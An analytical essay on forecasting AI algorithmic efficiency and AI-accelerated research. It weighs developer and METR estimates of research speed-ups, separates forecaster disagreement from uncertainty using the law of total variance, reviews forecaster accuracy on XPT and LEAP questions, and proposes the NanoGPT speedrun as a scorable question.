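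### Is the loop already strong enough?

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* also tests whether AI that does only part of the research could already sustain an acceleration. By this it means that progress would keep speeding up even if the number of researchers and the amount of compute stopped growing. The test uses the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), Epoch AI's scale of model capability:

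r × e × 6.5 > 1

Here e is the proportional increase in research effort from one more point on the index, and 6.5 is the number of points gained when effective compute grows about 2.7-fold. If r is 1, e has to exceed 15%.

When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, nobody had clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher. If the later estimate by Anthropic's engineers of a 4x speed-up is right, each point made them about 9% faster. This is below the threshold, and the paper says 4x is very likely an overestimate. It concludes that progress isn't yet accelerating by itself, but that the gain from each point is probably rising.

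That conclusion depends on the assumed rate of past progress. If efficiency has grown 10x a year instead of 3x, and the other inputs stay the same, the threshold falls to about 7%, below the 9% estimate. But 9% is the return in labour. If labour counts for a third of research effort, the return is only about 3% per point, well below either threshold. So the conclusion is probably right for the period it covers, but the paper's comparison of 9% with 15% is not the best reason to believe it.

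Two of the paper's authors are also cautious about it. In a July research note published by METR (2026), they describe the calibration as a loose first draft. They consider the effect of AI capability on the rate of algorithmic progress the most uncertain link in the model, and they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

An acceleration can also be large without sustaining itself. If AI doubles the pace of research and then improves no further, progress stays twice as fast but doesn't keep speeding up. Such a rise would count under METR's pilot question if it was large enough and lasted two years.

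### What developers report about themselves

Much of the evidence from 2026 comes from the companies that build the models. Their figures are useful because nobody else can observe the work inside these companies, but the companies choose what to measure and publish. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives figures up to October, and the table also includes figures from Anthropic and outside researchers.

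| Figure | What it measures | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 4x | Average productivity gain estimated by Anthropic's staff, spring 2026 | Developer's own report |
| 8x | Rise in lines of merged code per engineer per day, 2024 to the second quarter of 2026 | Anthropic, about itself |
| 100x | Growth in six months of the share of research compute used to run coding AI | OpenAI, about itself |
| 23% to 46% | Agents' estimated success on research tasks of two to four hours, March to October 2026 | OpenAI, about itself |
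| 13% to 35% | The same for tasks of four to eight hours | OpenAI, about itself |
| 1.4x to 2x | Increase in the value of technical workers' output | Workers' own estimates, gathered by METR |
| 2x | Current coding uplift | Kokotajlo's judgement |

None of these figures measures the rate of efficiency gains. Lines of code are a particularly poor guide, because AI can write long programs for unnecessary experiments. The 100-fold rise shows how much OpenAI's use of coding AI has grown, but the starting share is unknown and may have been tiny.

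Progress has been uneven across tasks. OpenAI estimates that agents succeeded in 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 35% of those that involved launching them and 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models. OpenAI says that people are still central to its research. If one stage of a project still needs a person, the time that stage takes limits how much faster work on the other stages can speed up the project.

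In a more informative survey, OpenAI's researchers said what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months. The median answers to two separate questions were 40% of their team's headcount and 30% of its compute. If a team with agents and 60% of its staff would be as productive as the full team without agents, the agents speed up its labour by 1/0.6, or about 1.7x. Similarly, the 30% answer implies that the agents are worth as much as having 1/0.7, or about 1.4x, the compute.

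If research effort depends only on labour and compute, with exponents that sum to 1, the two answers imply an exponent of 0.41 for labour. The agents would then multiply research effort by 1.7^0.41, or about 1.2. This calculation treats two medians as one person's views, and people may be poor judges of such trades. Still, the labour exponent is close to the one-third implied by spending shares, and the speed-up is within the range that METR's respondents gave. By the method used for the labour table, this speed-up would raise the growth of effective compute by only about 10%.

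### METR's assessment of Anthropic

In November 2026, METR published a much higher estimate from an 11-week study of Anthropic. According to CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI*, METR used confidential research, interviews and results from unreleased models. It found that Anthropic's models had improved on benchmarks 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. METR attributed perhaps 80% of the acceleration to AI but called this figure uncertain. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives a range of about 1.3x to 3x for the speed-up, compared with March 2024 to October 2025.

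METR was confident that the acceleration didn't come from faster growth in training compute. It also found no convincing evidence of a bottleneck that would slow progress over the next year. But it judged that AI couldn't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important stages of training without human help.

Linch (2026) argues in *AI is already massively speeding up AI research* that a doubling of overall progress understates the effect on research. AI help doesn't directly give Anthropic more chips or data, and research has diminishing returns, so research work must have sped up by far more than a factor of two. If 80% of the 1.9x acceleration came from AI, AI alone raised the pace of progress to about 1.7 times its old level. As a rough estimate using the labour table's assumptions, that would require efficiency to grow 2.8 times as fast and research labour to be about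 21 times as productive.

This is hard to reconcile with the 4x that Anthropic's staff reported. Labour may account for more than a third of research effort, especially if AI helps people choose experiments as well as code them. Algorithms may also have been a larger part of past progress. If efficiency was already growing 10x a year, the required labour speed-up would fall to about 11x. Or METR's central estimate may be too high. At the low end of its range, 1.3x, the same calculation gives a labour speed-up of almost exactly 4x.

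The attribution to AI is the weakest part of the result. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, points out that Anthropic commissioned the report and redacted the evidence METR had found most useful for its estimate, on the grounds that it might help competitors. Anthropic was also about to sell shares to the public. Outsiders can't check the 80%, though this doesn't show that METR was wrong. The figure also matters to Anthropic's safety rules, because its July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 refers to a threshold for "dramatic AI-attributable acceleration". Faster progress from another cause, such as better data bought from outside, wouldn't count towards that threshold.

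The 1.9x acceleration and the threefold rise in METR's pilot use different baselines. The pilot compared future growth with growth from 2018 to 2024, while the Anthropic study used a later period in which progress was already faster. Ho and colleagues estimated that the capabilities of the best models grew about twice as fast after April 2024 as before. If that estimate and the 1.9x figure are both right, Anthropic's recent pace is about 3.7 times the older one, which would be fast enough for the pilot's question to resolve yes if it lasted two years.

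That multiplication combines two uncertain estimates, one for the best models from all companies and one for Anthropic alone. Both rely on benchmarks, whereas the pilot's imaginary panel would judge economic value. But the result means a forecaster can't treat 1.9x as evidence that the pilot's threshold is far away.

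## Separating disagreement from uncertainty

When a panel's forecasts of efficiency growth run from 1.5x to 16x a year, its members may disagree with one another, each of them may be unsure, or both. Charts often don't make clear which. For LEAP, Murphy and colleagues draw bands that cover the middle of the experts' median forecasts, so a wide band means that the experts disagree. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) shades the area between the median 10% forecast and the median 90% forecast, so a wide band means that a typical respondent is unsure. The LEAP band would shrink to a line if all the experts gave the same median, even with a huge range around it, and the band in the 2026 paper would shrink to a line if every respondent were certain of a different number.

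### The law of total variance

The variance of a set of values is their average squared distance from the mean, and the standard deviation is its square root. Suppose someone picks a forecaster i at random and then draws an outcome X from that forecaster's distribution. The law of total variance says that

Var(X) = E[Var(X | i)] + Var(E[X | i])

The first term is the mean of the individual variances, which measures within-forecaster uncertainty. The second is the variance of the individual means, which measures between-forecaster disagreement. The law holds for distributions of any shape.

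In an invented example, five forecasters give median yearly factors of 1.5x, 2x, 3x, 6x and 16x. Their medians average 0.587 on the log₁₀ scale, or about 3.9x a year. On that scale, each forecaster's uncertainty is bell-shaped, so the median and the mean are the same.

| Median yearly factor | OOM/year | Distance from the mean | Squared distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5x | 0.176 | −0.411 | 0.169 |
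| 2x | 0.301 | −0.286 | 0.082 |
| 3x | 0.477 | −0.110 | 0.012 |
| 6x | 0.778 | 0.191 | 0.036 |
| 16x | 1.204 | 0.617 | 0.380 |

The squared distances average 0.136, which is the between-forecaster variance. If each forecaster has a standard deviation of 0.20, the within-forecaster variance is 0.20², or 0.04. The total variance is 0.176, and disagreement makes up 77% of it.

If each forecaster's standard deviation is instead 0.40, the forecaster at 3x puts half of her probability between 1.6x and 5.6x, rather than between 2.2x and 4.1x. The within-forecaster variance rises to 0.16 and the total to 0.296. The share due to disagreement therefore falls to 46%, even though the central forecasts are unchanged and the forecasters disagree as much as before.

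Disagreement's share of the total variance is sensitive to extreme views. The forecaster at 16x accounts for more than half of the between-forecaster variance. Without that forecaster, the between-forecaster variance falls to 0.051, and disagreement's share falls from 77% to 56% with the smaller standard deviation. The share also depends on the scale used. If the calculation uses the yearly factors instead of their logarithms, disagreement accounts for 67% of the variance in the first case and 26% in the second.

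Disagreement's share of the variance can also change with the length of the forecast. If the five people are unsure about a constant yearly rate, both variances grow 16-fold over four years and the share stays at 77%. If they are instead unsure about how much each year's rate will vary independently around an average, good and bad years partly cancel out. Each person's variance then grows only fourfold, and disagreement rises to 93% of the variance in the four-year total.

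### From a few quantiles to a variance

Panelists give quantiles, so researchers have to assume a shape for each person's distribution before they can calculate its variance. In a normal distribution, the 25th and 75th percentiles are 1.349 standard deviations apart. Suppose a forecaster's 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles are 2.2x, 3x and 4.1x. The outer two are 0.27 apart on a log₁₀ scale, so if her distribution is normal on that scale, its standard deviation is 0.20.

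Many answers don't fit the assumed curve exactly, so researchers choose the curve whose quantiles come closest to the panelist's, usually by minimising the sum of squared differences. Suppose a panelist gives 2x, 3x and 8x because she sees a chance of very fast progress. A bell curve on the log₁₀ scale is symmetrical and can't reproduce her lopsided answer, so the best-fitting one has a median of 3.6x rather than the 3x she gave.

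A bell curve also extends in both directions without limit. With a standard deviation of 0.20, the forecaster whose estimate is 1.5x a year would be assigning a 19% chance to algorithms becoming less efficient, which makes little sense if developers can keep using last year's methods. A gamma distribution, which has a lower limit but no upper one, would avoid the problem. Murphy and colleagues use gamma distributions for quantities with one limit and beta distributions for those with two, such as percentages.

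The method is weakest in the tails, because variance depends heavily on extreme outcomes and three quartiles contain no information about them. In the five-person example, curves with heavier tails than the bell curves (Student's t distributions with three degrees of freedom) would fit the panelists' quartiles equally well. Using them raises the within-forecaster variance from 0.04 to 0.093 and reduces disagreement from 77% of the total variance to 59%. Asking for 5% and 95% values as well would narrow the choice of curves.

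### What two surveys found

Murphy and colleagues fitted a distribution to each LEAP panelist's 25th, 50th and 75th percentile estimates, mixed the distributions into one, and split its variance into disagreement between forecasters and uncertainty within each forecaster's own estimates. Across all the quantile questions in the first three waves, disagreement made up 51% of the experts' variance and uncertainty 49%.

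Karger and colleagues asked economists, AI specialists, superforecasters and members of the public for 10th, 50th and 90th percentile forecasts of the US economy. These percentiles give more information about the tails than quartiles do. Uncertainty made up roughly 80% of the variance in the economists' forecasts of growth, labor force participation (the share of adults who work or are looking for work) and wealth inequality. The table shows some of the results behind both averages.

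| Forecast | Group | Uncertainty | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| US work hours assisted by generative AI, 2025 | LEAP experts | 65% | 35% |
| The same, 2030 | LEAP experts | 53% | 47% |
| US ride-hailing trips in driverless cars, 2030 | LEAP experts | 53% | 47% |
| Share of new-drug sales from AI-discovered drugs, 2030 | LEAP experts | 41% | 59% |
| US economic growth, 2030 | Economists | 84% | 16% |
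| US labor force participation, 2030 | Economists | 88% | 12% |
| The same, 2050 | Economists | 60% | 40% |

Both averages describe quantities other than algorithmic efficiency, and the shares vary a good deal from one question to the next. Economic growth and labor force participation have long official records, which may lead people to similar central forecasts. Algorithmic efficiency has a short and disputed record, so disagreement might well make up a larger share, but this is a guess.

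For work hours in 2030, a simpler comparison supports the LEAP result without fitted curves. The middle half of the experts' median forecasts ran from 9% to 30%. The median 25th-percentile forecast was 9% and the median 75th-percentile forecast was 28%, so a typical expert's own range was about as wide as the spread between experts.

The economic survey also separated two kinds of disagreement. Respondents gave the probability of "rapid" AI progress by 2030 and forecast the economy both overall and in that scenario. Karger and colleagues attributed 16.1% of the variance in economists' growth forecasts for 2030 to disagreement about what a given level of AI would do to the economy, and only 0.3% to disagreement about how likely rapid progress was.

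The second figure is small partly because the economists expected rapid AI progress to add little to growth by 2030. Their median growth forecasts were 2.0% in the slow scenario, 2.6% in the moderate one and 3.3% in the rapid one. A quarter of them gave the rapid scenario a probability of 6.7% or less, and another quarter gave it 20% or more. Moving 13 percentage points of probability to the rapid scenario, about the difference between 6.7% and 20%, adds less than 0.2 points to expected growth. Growth forecasts within the rapid scenario varied much more, with the middle half running from 2.9% to 4.5%. People can disagree strongly about the pace of AI and still give similar growth forecasts, so this result is not evidence that the economists agree about algorithms.

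Karger and colleagues also note that two people may imagine different AI systems when they read the same scenario, so some apparent disagreement about economics could be disagreement about AI. They think the effect was small, because respondents who departed from the descriptions mostly did so in the same way, by assuming faster progress in thinking tasks and slower progress in robotics.

They also had to remove between 11% and 21% of the economists' answers, depending on the question, because they were inconsistent. For example, a respondent might give a 40% chance to a scenario in which growth averages 8%, but forecast overall growth of 3% with a standard deviation of one percentage point. That overall range is too narrow for any forecast for the other scenarios to reconcile the two answers. The people removed tend to be those with the narrowest ranges, so removing them probably raises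 the measured share of uncertainty somewhat.

The published efficiency forecasts don't allow the same calculation. Hadshar's ranges for the XPT question use the group's median answer at each percentile, so they don't show how far apart the participants were. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025), the pilot study described earlier, had only eight experts. With so few, the true variance between experts could plausibly be from 0.4 to 4 times the measured variance, even if the population is normally distributed.

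The pilot also asked for the probability of an event, for which the variance splits differently. If a forecaster gives probability p, the variance of the yes-or-no outcome is p(1 − p). For two forecasters who answer 8% and 20%, this variance averages 0.117, while the variance between their answers is 0.004. Disagreement is therefore only 3% of the total, even though one probability is two and a half times the other. This percentage isn't comparable with one from a question about a quantity.

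### False disagreement

Under the law of total variance, any difference between central forecasts counts as disagreement, even if it comes from a mistake. Reading forecasters' rationales and asking follow-up questions can reveal many of these mistakes.

| Cause | Example | What to look for in the rationale | Follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different readings | One panelist counts distilled models and another leaves them out | What the panelist is counting | Ask whether a borderline model would count |
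| Unit mistakes | A panelist enters a four-year gain as a yearly one | Reasons that imply a different number | Show her the gain her answer implies by 2030 and ask her to confirm it |
| Rounding | 2.4x becomes 2x, and 2.6x becomes 3x | Calculations that end in a less round number | Ask for the total gain over four years |
| Stale data | One panelist starts from a 2024 estimate and another from a newer one | The sources and their dates | Give everyone the same update and ask again |
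| Strategic answers | A panelist exaggerates to influence readers | Arguments too weak for the number | Ask separately for her own view and for her prediction of other people's |

Different readings of a question can produce very large gaps between forecasts. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey of AI researchers in which the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labor. Even with the same definition, changing the question's framing moved the estimates by 10 to 15 years. The differing definitions of past efficiency growth could similarly affect forecasts of future growth.

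Clearer definitions would not remove all disagreement. Sarma and colleagues conclude that people with similar training who work in the same organisation and look at the same data often reach very different conclusions. Their report mainly reviews other people's work, and language models drafted most of it under human direction and fact-checking. But the LEAP rationales also include experts who drew different conclusions from the same recent history. One thought that progress since ChatGPT's release gave no reason to expect rapid progress over the next five years. Another called the past three years "qualitatively immense" and thought they could lead to highly autonomous systems.

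A misreading is hard to find if respondents have no place to mention it in the survey. In the comments on *Introducing LEAP*, the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement of the panel, a reader suggested ending each survey with an optional prompt for further thoughts. The answers might reveal that a panelist found a question confusing.

In a small group, one unit mistake can greatly change how much of the variance appears to come from disagreement. Suppose the forecaster at 16x a year in the earlier example meant 16x over four years, which is 2x a year. Correcting the answer reduces the between-forecaster variance from 0.136 to 0.044. If each forecaster's own distribution has a standard deviation of 0.20, the share of total variance due to disagreement falls from 77% to 52%.

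Mixing intervals with different confidence levels in one chart is a related mistake. Hadshar's summary table gives an 80% interval for Epoch AI that starts at 0.21 OOM/year and an interval for the superforecasters, labeled 90%, that ends at 0.20. If Epoch's distribution is bell-shaped, its 90% interval starts at about 0.15 and overlaps the superforecasters' range, although the central forecasts still differ.

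Rounding can exaggerate small differences. If one person believes 2.4x and another 2.6x, they are 0.03 apart on the log₁₀ scale, but 0.18 apart if they round to 2x and 3x. According to *Measuring subjective probabilities* (Bruine de Bruin and Carman, 2018), surveys that ask for probabilities typically get more answers of 50% than seems reasonable, perhaps because some people use it to mean "I don't know". Organisers could ask anyone who answers 50% whether they think the two outcomes are equally likely or have no idea.

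People can also misreport their uncertainty. The US Survey of Consumer Expectations asks households to divide probability among ranges of future inflation. Comerford's *Response Bias in Survey Measures of Expectations* examined answers from 117,000 respondents and found considerable reporting bias in these distributions. It also found that some kinds of people were more likely to skip the question. A simple verbal question had neither problem. AI researchers are probably more comfortable with probabilities than the average household, so the bias may be smaller on an expert panel. Still, organisers could ask panelists whether efficiency will grow faster or slower than in recent years and check each answer against the panelist's numbers.

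Stale data can be a problem even within one survey if the survey stays open for months. Karger and colleagues collected answers from October 2025 to February 2026. Someone who answered at the end could have seen several months of AI releases that the first respondents hadn't. If later answers are consistently higher, some of the apparent disagreement is due to when people answered.

Strategic answers are the hardest to detect, because someone who distorts a number can distort the reasons too. An employee of an AI company might want the public to expect fast progress, or a campaigner might want to raise an alarm. Anonymity and accuracy prizes reduce the temptation but don't remove it. A panelist whose forecast is far above what she expects from her colleagues may be exaggerating, or may know something they don't.

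### False agreement

Forecasters with similar medians can expect different futures. Suppose one forecaster thinks that efficiency will grow 6x a year if AI speeds up research and 1.5x if it doesn't, and considers the two equally likely. Taking the midpoint on a logarithmic scale gives a median of 3x. A second forecaster also has a median of 3x, but expects that rate whether or not AI speeds up research. Clear evidence that AI was speeding up research would move the first forecaster to 6x and leave the second at 3x.

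Organisers can detect this by asking for conditional forecasts, as METR did when it asked how various test results would change people's answers. Forecasters' rationales also help. In Wave 4 of LEAP, some people explained high company valuations by a bubble and others by AI agents, and the two groups would react in opposite ways to a fall in share prices.

In the same wave, the Forecasting Research Institute asked when three companies with five or fewer employees would each be worth $10 billion. The median date was the end of 2031 for the public, 2032 for experts and 2033 for superforecasters, and the median forecaster in each group gave a 5% chance that it would happen by the end of 2027. Here too, the groups could agree this closely on dates while disagreeing about what would make such companies possible.

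Groups can also give similar forecasts on average while the members of each group disagree. The Institute compared its four professional groups two at a time on questions about AI progress, and only 32 of 408 comparisons (7.8%) showed a statistically significant difference, against the 5% expected by chance. Yet when asked whether AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics by 2040, a quarter of the experts gave a probability of 30% or less and another quarter gave at least 81%. Economists and computer scientists may have similar medians because both groups include people with very different views.

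A narrow spread can also come from a shared source. If most panelists start from the estimate that pre-training efficiency rose about 3x a year, their forecasts will cluster around 3x whether or not that estimate is right. Ho and colleagues' 95% interval for the estimate corresponds to a standard deviation of about 0.12 OOM/year, but forecasts that all adjust 3x slightly might have a standard deviation of only 0.05 OOM/year. Adding more panelists would average out their individual adjustments but not any error in the original estimate.

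Agreement among forecasters may come from the survey itself. Karger and colleagues suggest that their respondents may have relied too heavily on historical data, which the survey displayed prominently next to the questions. Organisers can test for this by showing a past rate of 3x to a random half of the panel and 16x to the other half. If the two halves give very different forecasts, the agreement within each half comes largely from the number it was shown. A simpler check is to ask panelists which estimate they started from and how much they would change their forecast if that estimate turned out to be wrong.

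Separate methods can also share sources. Sarma and colleagues think the move towards earlier predicted dates for AGI is more convincing because surveys, prediction markets and compute-based models all show it, although they warn that these methods share serious limitations. Survey respondents and traders can read the compute-based models before they answer or trade, so agreement among the three methods may be much weaker evidence than agreement among three independent ones.

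## What the accuracy record shows

One way to choose between forecasters who disagree is to check who has been right before. *Forecasting forecaster accuracy* (Himmelstein, Atanasov and Budescu, 2021) analyses two seasons of a geopolitical forecasting tournament and cites growing evidence that accurate forecasters tend to stay accurate. But few forecasts of algorithmic efficiency have been scored, so the evidence has to come from questions about other things, such as AI test scores, and may not apply to efficiency.

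### The 38 resolved XPT questions

In September 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute published its analysis of the 38 of 172 XPT questions that had resolved. They covered bioweapons, nuclear weapons, renewable energy, carbon capture and AI. *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the institute's summary of the results, compares accuracy in standard deviations. The last column converts each gap into a percentile, assuming scores follow a bell curve.

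| Comparison | Gap in standard deviations | Equivalent to moving from the 50th percentile to the |
|---|---|---|
| Least accurate and most accurate XPT groups | 0.18 | 57th |
| An individual forecast and the median of all forecasts | About 1 | 84th |
| The median XPT participant and educated members of the public | 1.82 lower | 3rd |

Superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own field scored nearly the same, and the differences between groups were not statistically significant. Taking the median forecast improved accuracy more than five times as much as moving from the worst group to the best. The median helps because errors partly cancel when some people guess too high and others too low.

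The record also doesn't help much in choosing between opinions. The Institute compared participants' short-run accuracy with their estimates of long-term risks and found correlations close to zero, so the most accurate forecasters didn't share a distinctive view of those risks. Nobody has published the same comparison for views on algorithmic efficiency. The Institute hopes to do something similar with LEAP by finding the panelists who were most accurate about programming tests and looking at what else they believe.

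### Trend extrapolation as a rival

The Institute also compared the participants with two simple rules. The no-change rule predicts that a quantity will keep its latest value, and the trend rule predicts that it will keep growing or shrinking as it has recently. Individual forecasters beat neither rule. The median forecast didn't beat the trend rule, and there was only weak evidence that it beat the no-change rule.

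These results depend partly on the choice of questions. The Institute points out that many were about unlikely events, which didn't happen, or slow-moving quantities, whose trends persisted. A rule that never predicts a surprise does well on such questions. Metaculus analysed all the AI forecasts on its own site to rebut a claim that its performance on yes-or-no questions was "near chance", and found that its combined forecasts robustly outperformed naive baselines. Such baselines may be easier to beat than trend extrapolation.

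People disagree about the trend in algorithmic efficiency, so extrapolating it doesn't give a single forecast to compare with a panel's. Extending the 3x a year estimated for pre-training gives a gain of 9x after two years, while extending MIRI's median of 16x a year for catch-up progress gives 256x. Even on question 48, the XPT question about image classifiers, the choice of starting date alone changed the extrapolated answer by a factor of two. Anyone testing a panel against a trend has to choose the data and the starting date before the outcome is known, because afterward it is easy to find a trend that would have beaten the panel.

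### The AI questions

The participants predicted AI progress less accurately than their overall scores suggest. The next table shows the probability each group gave to the results AI systems achieved.

| Measure | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU, exam questions from many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY, questions about long passages of text | 20.1% | 43.5% |
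| Gold-level performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

If these figures are the chances forecasters gave to a result at least as good as the actual one, a well-calibrated forecaster's figures should average about 50% over many questions. On four unrelated questions, such a forecaster would average 9.7% or less, as the superforecasters did, about one time in a thousand, and 24.6% or less, as the experts did, about one time in 25. But the same advances in language models raised all four results. If the results were perfectly correlated, the four questions would count as one, and the chances would be about one in ten and one in four. The true chances lie between these two cases, so the superforecasters were probably too cautious, while the evidence against the experts is weaker.

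The experts gave each result 2.2 to 3.7 times the probability that the superforecasters did, which favours the experts on AI. But the experts also expected more progress in climate technology, where their forecasts were less accurate than the superforecasters'. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, whereas the median superforecaster had predicted $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, compared with median forecasts of 0.32 million from the superforecasters and 0.60 million from the experts.

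The experts may therefore have done better on AI because they expected faster progress in general, rather than because they understood AI better. In that case, their record favours their forecasts of algorithmic efficiency only if progress in efficiency is more like progress in AI test scores than like the change in hydrogen prices.

### LEAP forecasts overtaken within weeks

LEAP's forecasts are more recent, but few have resolved. In Wave 4, the median expert predicted a best score of 14% in 2026 on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, but GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. The test's problems change over time, and later models may score lower on new ones, but the Forecasting Research Institute says the question will resolve at 33% or more.

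Some panelists had expected much more progress. The top quarter of superforecasters predicted a score of at least 60% by 2030, so the outcome is evidence against the median forecast but not against every panelist's forecast.

In Wave 8, panelists forecast the length of the longest software task that AI would complete with 80% reliability by the end of 2026, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. When the survey opened on April 20, the record was 1.5 hours. The median expert predicted 3.4 hours, the median superforecaster 3.5 and the median member of the public 3. On May 8, three days before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, according to the Forecasting Research Institute.

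That result already exceeds the public's median and covers 84% of the increase the median expert had expected by December. The expert forecast implied a doubling about every seven months from the start of the survey. That forecast could still be close to the final result, but only if progress nearly stops or METR revises its figures. A jump like this depends on when METR adds a model to its chart, so it doesn't mean that AI ability doubled in 18 days.

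One outcome above the median forecast is weak evidence of bias, because half of all outcomes should be above the median even when forecasters are unbiased. The LEAP results are more persuasive alongside the XPT results, since different panels erred in the same direction over several years. But all of these results concern language models on tests that developers were trying hard to pass.

On a less popular test, by contrast, forecasters slightly overestimated progress. On Metaculus, 49 people forecast how accurately AI would classify images after seeing only one example of each category. They expected 88.1% accuracy by December 2024, and the question resolved at 86.11%. This is only one question, but its subject and date are close to those of question 48.

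### Do panels underestimate efficiency too?

There is a reasonable case that the XPT forecasts of algorithmic efficiency are too low. The participants who underestimated AI test scores also answered question 48, and most of them expected efficiency to grow more slowly than in the past. Better algorithms were one cause of the higher scores, so these participants may have underestimated algorithmic progress too. And if panels are rarely more accurate than extrapolating the trend, a forecast below the trend needs a good reason.

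But test scores also rise when developers spend more on training compute. Suppose a panel correctly predicts that efficiency will grow 1.7x a year but expects training compute to grow only 2x a year, when it actually grows 5x. After two years, the panel expects effective compute to be (1.7 × 2)², or about 12, times higher, while the actual increase is (1.7 × 5)², or about 72 times, so the panel will underestimate test scores.

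The XPT forecasts suggest that something like this happened. The median superforecaster predicted that the most expensive AI experiment by the end of 2024 would use $35 million of compute. As Hadshar points out, this was probably already too low when the tournament closed in October 2022, because Epoch AI later estimated that GPT-4 had cost $50 million to train that August. The experts predicted $60 million. Their forecasts were higher than the superforecasters' for both spending and test scores, as one would expect if spending explained part of the error.

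Some teams expected low spending because they thought algorithms would improve. One team wrote that better algorithms, along with cheaper compute and pre-trained models, would make large language models less expensive to train. A forecaster who reasons this way can underestimate spending and test scores while overestimating efficiency gains. General caution about AI is therefore a poor guide to whether someone will overestimate or underestimate those gains.

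The climate results weaken the case further, because they show that panels don't underestimate progress in every technology. Direct air capture needed investors to build expensive machines, whereas a better training method can spread as soon as someone publishes the code. Efficiency may be more like AI test scores in this respect, but efficiency gains on an old, fixed task also depend on someone continuing to work on it.

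Even if the superforecasters were too cautious on question 48, correcting for this would make only a modest difference. Replacing their median growth rate with the past trend raises the expected gain from 2024 to 2030 from about 13x to 26x, while the choice between pre-training and catch-up progress can change a forecast by a factor of 28 in only two years. The accuracy record is a reason to raise a below-trend forecast towards the trend, but not beyond it, and it doesn't show which trend is right.

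### What happened to question 48

A score for question 48, which was about the gain over AlexNet by the end of 2024, would be more direct evidence. The Institute's summary of the resolved questions does not include a result for it. The Institute says the 38 questions include "AI benchmarks and other AI progress indicators", which could cover question 48, so it is unclear whether anyone has scored it.

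OpenAI's leaderboard would not have provided a useful answer, because its latest entry was still the 44x gain from May 2019. Its files contain only a placeholder where researchers were meant to add the calculations behind new records.

The ranking of the forecasters could reverse depending on which figure is used to score them. Suppose one person predicted 50x for 2024 and another predicted 400x. If the organisers use the leaderboard's 44x, the first forecaster is off by 0.06 orders of magnitude and the second by 0.96. If a literature search finds a method that achieves 500x, the first is off by 1.00 and the second by 0.10. The first forecaster might have thought that research would slow down, or might have noticed that nobody was updating the leaderboard. Scoring against the leaderboard would reward both beliefs equally and give the no-change rule a perfect score.

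A literature search can find only what researchers chose to publish. Few people measure how quickly a modern network reaches the accuracy of one from 2012, so the best published figure would probably understate the gain. The organisers could cancel the question instead, but if they regularly cancel questions about neglected measures, the remaining questions will mostly cover measures that researchers still care about. Progress on those is likely to be faster, which will make panels look more pessimistic than they are.

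Somebody could still measure the answer directly by training networks whose designs were public by the end of 2024 until they reach 79.1% accuracy. This would take very little compute. EfficientNet needed about 6 × 10¹⁵ FLOP, which a computer performing 10¹⁴ operations a second would finish in a minute. Most of the work would be choosing, adapting and tuning the candidates. The result would be a minimum, since an untried network might be more efficient, but it would be much more informative than 44x.

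### A question that organisers could score

A better question would have a fixed target, public training runs, someone independent to measure the results, and a date within a year or two. The NanoGPT speedrun comes close. In this public competition, entrants use eight Nvidia H100 chips to train a small language model to a loss of 3.28 on FineWeb, a collection of web text, as quickly as they can. METR (2026) counts 77 records by 36 contributors between May 2024 and March 2026, which cut the time 31-fold, from 45 to 1.43 minutes. Each record comes with its code, so anyone can check it.

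The competition measures time, though, while a forecast of algorithmic efficiency is about FLOP. Upgrading a software library can make the chips work faster without reducing the number of operations. METR cites two analyses, by Parker Whitfill and Hans Gundlach, of the total gain since OpenAI trained GPT-2 in 2019. The table converts their figures using a seven-year period.

| What improved | Total gain | Gain per year |
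|---|---|---|
| Training time on fixed hardware (Whitfill) | 707x | 2.6x |
| Training cost (Gundlach) | About 75x | 1.9x |
| FLOP needed (both analyses) | About 27x to 41x | 1.6x to 1.7x |

A question about "efficiency in the NanoGPT speedrun" would therefore have at least three correct answers. The organisers could instead ask, "By December 31, 2027, what is the smallest number of FLOP that any public training script will have used to reach an average loss of 3.28 on FineWeb?" They would also need to specify which version of the data to use, how to count operations and how many repeat runs to average.

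An independent measurer should rerun the best entries instead of relying on the submitted figures. Reading the code isn't enough, because an AI agent called Station found that the speedrun's compiled code had been ignoring one of its settings for months without any human noticing. A record run takes 1.43 minutes on eight chips, so a hundred repetitions would take only about 19 chip-hours. OpenAI's leaderboard depended on volunteers and received no submissions, so the organisers would have to appoint and pay the measurer at the start.

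With a resolution date within a year or two, people would be more likely to still be competing, and forecasters could learn from the result in time to improve their next answer. Two years is also long enough to distinguish the main views. Efficiency would grow about 2.9x over that period at 1.7x a year and 9x at 3x a year, a gap too large for a 20% measurement error to obscure. The organisers could also ask how many new records people would submit, to help distinguish slow research from a lack of attempts.

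They should enter at least two trend rules alongside the panel. Extending the seven-year trend in training time gives another 6.5x speedup in two years, while extending the trend since May 2024 gives 42x. The second trend may be hard to sustain, because many of the early records came from catching up with known methods. METR splits the 31x speedup into factors of 6.7x from techniques that entrants took directly from papers or software libraries, 3.0x from adaptations of existing ideas and only 1.6x from ideas invented for the speedrun.

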